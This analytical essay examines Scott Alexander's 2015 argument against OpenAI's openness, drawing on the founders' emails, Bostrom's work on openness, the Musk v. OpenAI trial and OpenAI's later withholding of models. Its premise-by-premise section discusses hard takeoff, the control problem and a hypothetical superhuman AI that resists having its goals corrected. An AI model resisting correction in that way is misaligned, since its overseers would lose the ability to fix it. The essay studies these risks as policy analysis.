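# Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" and the comparison of open AI to giving everyone nuclear weapons

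## OpenAI's promise of 2015 and the meanings of "open"

*Should AI Be Open?* is an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015. He was responding to OpenAI, a research laboratory that had launched six days earlier with a promise to share its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Alexander compared such sharing to sending every household the plans for an unstable nuclear bomb. The blog's readers included both a general audience and people who worked on the dangers of AI. The essay has 798 comments, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies the risks of powerful technologies, republished it with the same date.

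How well the nuclear comparison fits depends on what OpenAI offered to give away, and the offer was vaguer than its admirers or critics suggested.

### The announcement

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its launch statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) named two co-chairs, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The founding team also included seven other engineers and scientists. Donors including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

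The billion-dollar figure was partly meant to impress. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' messages, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog posts have since made public. On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce a billion, and that he would cover whatever nobody else did.

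In its statement, OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. It would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Encouraging researchers to publish is a good deal weaker than requiring them to, and the statement contains nothing about handing out finished AI systems.

In the copy of OpenAI's announcement that Conn (2015) posted on launch day, in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. On OpenAI's page today, the phrase is "as possible", without "safely". Alexander quoted the shorter wording when he attacked the promise on 17 December, so someone had probably edited the page within the week. The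 change matters because "safely" was the only word in the sentence that let safety limit distribution.

In private, the founders had more reservations. Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back. In another email, dated 20 November 2015 and published by OpenAI (2024), Altman planned a rule for the bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. So the founders had an exception for dangerous work in mind at the launch, but the public heard almost nothing about it.

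### The fear of Google

Altman's first email to Musk on the subject, of 25 May 2015, has the reasoning at its barest. Altman thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of non-profit. (The nuclear analogy was in the founders' heads, then, half a year before Alexander turned it against them. Altman meant it as a model for gathering talent.)

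OpenAI's founders were concerned less about secrecy than about who would own a machine at least as capable as a person if a company like Google built one. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported on launch day that much of the field's research went on inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Those companies often published what they found, but commercial interests still guided the work.

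Musk gave a more colourful version under oath in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission. He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also described a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk reasoned that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

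This is only Musk's account of a private conversation, and he had a lawsuit to win. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims. Emails from the time do show that he had this fear. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails give less support to the idea that openness was the purpose of OpenAI. In Altman's messages, openness seems to be one means among several, with the details left for later.

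### Many AIs against one

OpenAI's founders debated over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. According to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), they decided that a large number would be safer because competing systems would act as checks and balances on one another.

Musk and Altman made this case to the technology journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Alexander's essay reproduces at length. Musk described two schools of thought, one for many AIs and one for few, and said that many was probably good. Altman wanted AI to strengthen individuals and be free to all, rather than create one entity a million times more powerful than any human. Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open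 source and "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Those who adapted the work would not have to share what they made, so a secretive competitor could use all of it without contributing anything in return.

Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a villain like Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Musk called this an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that society survives its villains because most people are good and together can contain the rest, and that many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

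This works only if the AIs are close enough in capability that the majority can outmatch a rogue, defending is not much harder than attacking, and the people who hold the AIs can control them. In the passages Alexander quotes, Altman did not argue that any of these conditions would hold. The people who worried most about AI at the time doubted all three.

Their vocabulary came largely from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to superhuman AI, perhaps in weeks rather than decades, that happens too fast for people to test the system or respond along the way. The control problem is how to get a very capable AI to do what its makers intend and to accept correction. It is hard because a computer follows the instructions it has, which may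 differ from what the programmer meant, and because a machine cleverer than its programmers might anticipate a repair and prevent it.

Both sides already knew these ideas. Alexander counted Musk, Altman and Thiel among the people at OpenAI who had read Bostrom, and referred his own readers to the book. Bostrom had also presented his warning at the TED conference in March 2015, and Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute for Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, publicly replied that AI would empower people rather than exterminate them. Lashinsky (2015) recounted the exchange in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, which introduced OpenAI to business readers.

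The fullest examination of the many-AIs argument is also by Bostrom, in his paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). He discusses the control problem alongside what he calls the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever commands a powerful AI uses it for the common good. Musk and Altman were talking mostly about the political problem. Bostrom concedes much of their argument there, because a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits if everyone has the same algorithms.

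Bostrom is much more critical of the founders on the question of control. Having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will stay under human command or serve human interests. He notes that competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species. AIs built from the same template may also share a flaw. This seems the most damaging of his objections, because many AIs protect people from a faulty one only if the others do not have the same fault, and the founders' remedy of giving every laboratory the same source code makes a shared fault more likely.

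Bostrom also questions whether defence can keep up with attack. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive, each additional group able to make one raises the chance that somebody releases it, even if most groups mean well.

He does describe a way the founders' hope could succeed. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, and the AIs would compete for human customers much as companies do, with none strong enough to seize control. But companies operate under a state that can enforce the law. Without such a state, Bostrom suggests, people might have to seek a strong power's protection, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe. He concludes that nobody can yet tell whether having many AIs would help with control. Altman's argument is therefore a reasonable response to the risk of monopoly, but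 a much weaker response to the risk of malfunction.

### Doubts in the first week

Other critics had different concerns from Alexander's. Higginbotham welcomed the laboratory but regretted that it included no one from outside the technology industry, such as officials from Washington or activists who thought that algorithms already treated people unfairly. OpenAI aimed at a good outcome for all, but Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation, asked in MIT Technology Review (2015), "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Lin pointed out that some of the backers had libertarian views that the public might not share, and that Tesla had chosen to test its self-driving technology on public roads. He thought things could still go wrong without a profit motive.

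Lin's question is especially awkward for the many-AIs argument, because a handful of people would still decide what to release and when. The founders wanted everybody to have an AI that extends their own will, presumably because nobody would then need to define the good outcome. But Altman's planned board vote on dangerous technology gave the power over releases to a few directors.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who had chaired that year's NIPS, the main academic conference in the field, doubted that OpenAI's algorithms would be worth as much as people supposed. He argued in the Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015) that a machine-learning algorithm is only a recipe. Making the cake also requires ingredients, which are the data, and an oven, which is a very large computing facility. Google and Facebook could give their algorithms away because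 the value of their businesses lay in the data they kept. If Lawrence was right, OpenAI's openness would do less good than its founders hoped, and also less harm than Alexander feared, at least while data and computers stayed scarce.

### Recipe, kitchen and cake

Lawrence's image helps to separate three practices that all go by the name "open".

Open science means publishing research findings and methods, with or without the code or the trained model. Researchers at Google and Facebook did this in 2015 whenever they presented a paper at a conference like NIPS. A competent reader could learn how a system worked but would still have to build their own.

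Open source is an older software term for publishing a system's code so that anyone can run, change and build on it. In the debate of 2015, people often used it for publishing methods as well. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), the research group EleutherAI brought the term to large AI models when it released GPT-NeoX-20B with its training code, data and weights. There is still no agreed definition of open source AI. The most influential one comes from the Open Source Initiative, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises it as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose.

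Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. When a developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and retrain it, even if the data and training code stay secret. The developer can then do little to control how the model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. If a model is closed, outsiders can reach it only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor users, restrict them or withdraw the model.

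People still confuse these practices, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) warns against equating open weights with open science. In 2015 nobody clearly distinguished them. OpenAI's statement mentioned papers, blog posts, code and patents together, and Altman then told Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone, which, read literally, would include trained models. Alexander wrote of making AI "findings open source", which combines sharing research with sharing code. Bostrom, who knew of no earlier academic work on the question, listed source code, science and data separately but left out trained weights.

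The distinction bears directly on Alexander's fear of a careless developer who downloads the plans, puts them into a supercomputer and flips a switch. Somebody who has only read a paper would still have to write code, find data and train a model, while somebody with the weights of a finished model needs little more than a machine to run it on. OpenAI's written promise did not mention weights.

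## The argument of the post, premise by premise

Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex opens with H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs three decades before anyone had one. Alexander imagines that some elites of the time took Wells seriously and worried that the first nation with the bomb, such as America, could rule the world. In 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project and learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country to monopolize. Their physicists then find a design that needs no uranium. Anyone who understands the principles can build it from parts of a Model T engine, but a bomb with a mistake in it will usually explode while being built and destroy the hemisphere. The elites declare victory over atomic despotism and mail the instructions to every home on Earth. Within a week, both hemispheres are destroyed, as Alexander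 says was predictable.

Nobody in the parable wants to blow anything up. The elites mean well, and a household could cause an explosion by mistake. The danger therefore remains even if Altman was right when he told Levy that most people are good and can together contain the villains.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thinks that Levy's question about Dr. Evil misses the danger. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, he writes, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control one. Alexander replaces the villain with a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

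Dr. Amoral would win any fair fight, so Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good's side an advantage. Publication removes that advantage. If Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI, posts them online and then pauses to test, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them that day. Open source therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

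Alexander does not number his steps, but the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer who skips safety work is faster.
2. Whoever downloads a published design can run it at full power.
3. AI may go through a hard takeoff.
4. Control is difficult and needs long testing before the jump.
5. Concentrated power is a lesser evil than extinction.

Therefore openness is a bad trade.

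Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy. Many developers would then have AIs of about equal strength, people could adjust them until they cooperated, and the main remaining danger would come from who owned them. A careless developer's faulty AI would be no stronger than other developers' AIs.

Alexander thinks a hard takeoff ruins the plan for open AI even if control is easy, because Dr. Evil could then use the AI and "we shouldn't be giving him all our research". His argument therefore depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the difficulty of control. He says little about a slow takeoff in which control stays difficult, and he gives no probability for a hard takeoff. He seems to think he doesn't need one, since he is weighing extinction against benefits he considers modest.

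### What a downloaded plan is worth

Alexander argues in one sentence that carelessness is faster because it saves years of testing. This is too strong as a general rule. A company that sells AI needs it to do what customers ask, so some work on control also improves the product.

The premise is more convincing for the last stage of a race. Bostrom supposes that a developer can add some necessary safeguard only once the rest of the AI works, and that doing so takes six months. A developer a year ahead can add it and keep the lead, but one three months ahead must choose between safety and the lead. He also considers a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could accept. Openness is harmful here because it shrinks leads. If everybody has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data. Openness also adds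 competitors, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who was promoting a petition for transparency in AI, answered the post directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so Dr. Amoral might download the plans but have no machine to run them on. He also argued that such a machine would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop it, provided the public was overwhelmingly hostile to secret projects.

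Hibbard was right about the hardware, and Alexander has since conceded this, writing in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that at the time "we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". In the original post, though, Dr. Amoral already owns a supercomputer. Hibbard's reply answers the worry about a hobbyist, but it is a much weaker answer to the worry about a large, careless company, which governments may not want to stop.

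How much a published idea helps a small developer depends on what else is scarce. Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* finds each idea in the same time with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all.

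If *ry* is 0.1 and five ideas are missing, a team of twenty is about 62,000 times as likely to succeed as the loner. If other people have published four of the five, the team is only nine times as likely to succeed. So openness greatly helps a small group if powerful enough computers are already available when the last idea is found. If computers are the bottleneck, openness favours whoever owns the most of them, usually governments and rich companies. Alexander had the first situation in mind and Hibbard the second.

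### From cows to spears to bombs

Alexander's main reason to expect a hard takeoff is that evolution has already produced one. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He imagines a zoological IQ that measures how much evolutionary work each brain required. Nematodes might score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. On this scale, only a tenth of a point separates *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, from modern humans, who have to pass laws to protect lions.

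He adds that the limits on human intelligence are rather stupid. A bigger brain would not fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might cause cancer. Computers have neither problem. Once researchers have the few principles needed for cow-level intelligence, reaching human level may take a line of code that sets the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and reaching superintelligence may take another zero.

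The step from spears to bombs is weak evidence for this. People who lived twenty thousand years ago had much the same brains as the physicists of the Manhattan Project. What they lacked was knowledge, which took millennia to pile up. Hibbard's second argument is about exactly this: intelligence depends on knowledge as well as resources, and gaining knowledge means interacting with the world, which takes time. (An AI can copy what other AIs have learned much faster than a child can go through school, so the delay may be shorter than the human record suggests.)

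Hibbard also doubted that AI could be improved simply by adding a zero to the number of neurons. In mammals, the number of connections per neuron rises with brain size, so ten times the neurons may need far more than ten times the wiring. Developers later made a lot of progress by scaling up models tenfold at a time, but each increase took more chips and electricity.

Hibbard did not share the founders' optimism either. He expected a slow takeoff to end with a few large AIs, because intelligence earns money and money buys more intelligence. That would largely undermine the founders' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check.

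### The Riemann hypothesis

The post gives an example of a hard takeoff. A toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and would give the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*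 (2026), Alpöge says he chose the line of attack, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Outsiders could watch the steps by which AI reached this point. In 2025 the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 of them and equalled it in 36. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question about the zeros of the function that Riemann studied. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros behave as the hypothesis requires, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific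 American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

The pace then picked up. OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each settling a well-known open problem. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with an OpenAI result from that day and ends on 16 November.

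The proof came eleven years after the post, and no AI went from a cow's intelligence to a mathematician's in a month. People had years to use and test the systems in between. This counts against Alexander's picture, in which AI needs only a few principles and then a bigger number.

The final stretch is less reassuring. Claude went from failure to success in about three months, and the last run of discoveries took 41 days. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Ability can grow in steps and still catch people unprepared, which is much of what would make a hard takeoff dangerous.

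Nobody has started building the ring around the sun. A computer can check a proof without touching the physical world, whereas a builder has to find materials and wait for physical processes. The worry is that AI research may be more like mathematics than construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Humans did that research for most of the past eleven years. If AIs take it over, the pace of progress in those years is a poor guide to how fast it will go.

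In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that AI research will speed up but thinks it is lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AIs could act broadly on their own in the world, because people may be able to use it to solve the control problem. A commenter called Random Developer replied that such an AI would also be a fantastic assistant for building stronger AI, while lasting control might be much harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or impossible. A proof about prime numbers cannot show whether AI will help more with control or with building stronger AI.

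### Google Maps and the cliff

Alexander uses Google Maps to show that control is difficult. The program has a fairly simple task, excellent engineers have spent years on it, and tens of millions of people use it every day. It still occasionally directs someone over a cliff, or across an ocean and back to reach the corner shop, and Google patches these errors after they happen.

An AI more powerful than its makers may not accept a patch to its goals. Alexander imagines aliens who land, say they created humans and meant them to eat their children, and ask everyone to line up for the corrected gene. People would understand what the aliens had intended, but they would still fight. Developers also could not rely on tests of a cow-level AI after it jumped to superhuman intelligence, since "superhumans have a lot more ways to cause trouble than cows do".

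Snider's evidence on this point is that Claude was trustworthy enough for Alpöge to leave it unsupervised for weeks. This is real progress since 2015, but Alexander would not accept good behaviour at one level of ability as proof of good behaviour at the next.

A better objection is that if AI is hard to control, openness helps because more people can look for flaws, as millions of users help to find the routes in Google Maps that lead off cliffs. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may improve an AI's safety more than its performance, because developers constantly find out whether their AI works but seldom whether it is safe, which leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. He allows that an unusually conscientious group might do better without less careful outsiders, though most groups will believe they are unusually conscientious. The objection supports outside inspection more than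 publication, since a laboratory can let outside experts examine a system without giving every Dr. Amoral a copy.

### Monopoly against extinction

Alexander considers the monopolies that OpenAI's founders might fear and finds none as bad as human extinction. People once thought Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He answers the worry about inequality by saying that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that the rich will at worst have premium versions. If a company grows too strong, the government can regulate it or break it up. An AI's owner could escape the government only by defeating the American military before anyone could react, which assumes the fast takeoff that ruins OpenAI's plan anyway. Alexander also asks whether Larry Page, if Google did secretly take over the world, would be a worse ruler than some the world already has.

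All but the last of these reassurances rely on someone outside the monopoly who can still act, such as a competitor, a regulator or an army. A group that controlled a superintelligence might need no soldiers or workers and fear no rivals. If its rule never ended, it would damage the whole future, as extinction would. It is also unclear how we would know that "Dr. Good" really is good. Alexander treats the government as the regulator and does not consider that it might be the monopolist. Hibbard thought regulation was a weak safeguard anyway, because AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators. He most feared an AI that controls society by slipping persuasion into its everyday conversations.

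Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expresses a similar view in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) He used to think the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even good people will be tempted to abuse their position.

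Alexander's ranking therefore holds for a monopoly like Microsoft's but is doubtful for one that nobody could ever undo. This doubt does not justify OpenAI's plan. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise those in charge, and he wants scientists to be able to study the models, but he would still keep the weights away from terrorists.

### Which parts to open

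Alexander treated openness as a single choice, while Bostrom's paper, first released as an Oxford technical report in 2016, distinguishes between kinds of openness and between time periods.

Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term, because software costs little to copy and openness lets more people use it. Whether openness is desirable in the long term depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has reason to want superintelligence soon, if it would lengthen lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about whether humanity survives the transition. For that person, the tighter race is a serious drawback, and Bostrom thinks it matters more than any general speedup in research.

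A laboratory might try to combine openness with safety by publishing while AI is weak and closing before the dangerous stage. Early results would have spread by then anyway. But Bostrom argues that a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing. OpenAI had offered openness as a protection against monopoly, and that protection would do little if it ended just when a monopoly became possible.

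He has fewer doubts about sharing safety techniques, or about a project being open about its goals and governance. Publishing what an AI can do helps society prepare but may also spur on competitors.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, turned this into a practical proposal in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She considered complete secrecy and complete openness both really bad, and suggested deciding separately whether to release papers, data and code. She argued that researchers need papers and data, which are less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. Releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might be impossible to shut down. She would still publish some code, such as the part that defines the AI's goal, without the part that achieves it.

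That last idea partly addresses Hibbard's concern about secret code. His example was Volkswagen, which could misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. The idea would help less with today's models, because an outsider who knows a model's training objective still knows little about what the model has learned. Krakovna did not mention trained weights, but by her reasoning they belong with the dangerous code.

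### An act of desperation

In the last part of the post, Alexander asks why people who had read Bostrom would do this. He hopes that they know something he doesn't, or that they have made a simple error they will soon correct. He fears that the reason is competition. People in the field have given him the impression that it is heating up, with various Dr. Amorals moving so fast that no Dr. Good could both keep pace and stay careful.

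OpenAI then looked to Alexander "more like an act of desperation". A Dr. Good who was falling behind might gamble on openness, hoping for enough help from academics and open-source programmers to get ahead and have some time left for safety research. This more charitable reading weakens the case against the founders. The parable assumes that the world is safe until somebody posts the plans. If several careless teams were already close to the goal, keeping OpenAI's work secret would not have given Dr. Good the time to test. Altman had reasoned in much the same way in his first email to Musk.

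Alexander ended the post afraid that humanity would "blunder our way into extinction because cooperation problems are too hard for us". He said he would not second-guess people who knew more than he did, and could only hope that they would not skimp on safety research and had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". The board vote that Altman had privately planned would have been such a process.

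## The January 2016 emails and OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI's founders had Alexander's post by 2 January 2016, when Demis Hassabis emailed it to Musk. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the rival Google laboratory that Musk feared most. He congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then turned to the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. He wrote that openness was no "panacea" and that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the post for "some of the more obvious points" and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

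### Fifty-nine minutes

The whole chain appears in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints company emails from public records. In Universal Time, Hassabis wrote at 16:12 and Musk forwarded his message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman at 16:18. Sutskever replied at 17:06, and Musk answered him at 17:11, just under 59 minutes after Hassabis wrote. The printed time stamps seem to show Musk forwarding the message two hours before Hassabis sent it because they are in different time zones. The stamps on Musk's forward and Sutskever's reply carry no time zone, but only Pacific time for the first and Central time for the second put the messages in a possible order.

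Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized the post in one sentence, saying that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one. The summary is fair, except that it makes hardware an explicit condition, whereas Alexander had simply given Dr. Amoral a supercomputer. Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

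His conclusion was milder than Alexander's. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", for recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup", and nobody in the chain answered Hassabis.

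OpenAI had been public for 22 days. Other messages in the *OpenAI Email Archives* show that the remark about recruitment was deliberate. Three days before the launch, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match its competitors' pay. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook was giving one candidate $800,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering new recruits $175,000 plus a bonus. OpenAI could offer freedom to publish at little cost. Bostrom objected that a laboratory free to stop sharing whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing, and his objection applies exactly to this plan.

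Hassabis had interests of his own. On launch day, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's whole team massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". A less open OpenAI would have been a less attractive employer. But DeepMind also stood to gain from whatever OpenAI published, so self-interest does not clearly explain the warning. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies parkour. This was an early case of another organization, OpenAI's richest competitor, using its published methods.

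### What OpenAI published

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, and on 5 March the company replied with a blog post that included old emails. OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had understood all along that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and offered Sutskever's email and Musk's reply of "Yup" as proof. The post's main text quotes Sutskever's email only up to the word "science", leaving out the remark on recruitment that comes immediately after.

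OpenAI published the full email with the post, so it did not conceal the remark. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the whole passage, including the bracket, without comment, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* also quoted it in full. But in a court filing a year later, OpenAI (2025) ended the quotation at the same place, this time without an ellipsis.

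The missing words do little to help Musk, who read them in 2016 and agreed, but they are more awkward for OpenAI's dealings with everyone else. A researcher who joined because OpenAI shared its work did not know that its research director already saw the sharing as temporary and useful for hiring.

OpenAI had also hidden the name of the person who sent Musk the post. The copy in the 2026 trial record names Hassabis.

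### An argument about dates

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's claim that his donations of about $38 million came with conditions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's two stated conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit.

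The first of these had some support in OpenAI's founding certificate, which committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable". OpenAI's lawyers cited the emails alongside this clause and argued that everyone had read the clause as leaving room for secrecy. When Musk testified, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted him with the "Yup" and asked whether his own company, xAI, had made its advanced Grok models open source. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* records his answer as "No, but it will".

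The emails are good evidence that Musk knew openness would shrink. A less famous exchange is better evidence, because in it Brockman stated the plan plainly in an answer meant for a magazine. In March 2016, a fact-checker at Wired had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman sent Musk a draft reply. He wrote that this was best in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good".

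In these messages, Musk accepted secrecy for the sake of safety as AI came closer. Reading them as consent to closing a model for commercial reasons is a stretch. When OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk complained in a post that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice, Microsoft's lawyer later used the post in court to show that Musk had known of his grievance too long before he sued.

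On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and that Musk announced an appeal.

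The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to open-source its models, which SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) lists among Musk's complaints. Readers of OpenAI's web page about the dispute could easily miss this, because the company writes that jurors found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence" and does not mention the time limit.

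### The reasons for closing

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI publicly adopted Sutskever's plan. It still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and it promised to share more work on safety and policy. To address the race that Alexander feared, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first.

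In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a major model for safety reasons for the first time. The model, GPT-2, was a language model, a system that learns to write by predicting text. OpenAI published a paper and the weights of a small version but held back the full model, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Levy had raised this concern about deliberate misuse in his Dr. Evil question, which Alexander had thought beside the point.

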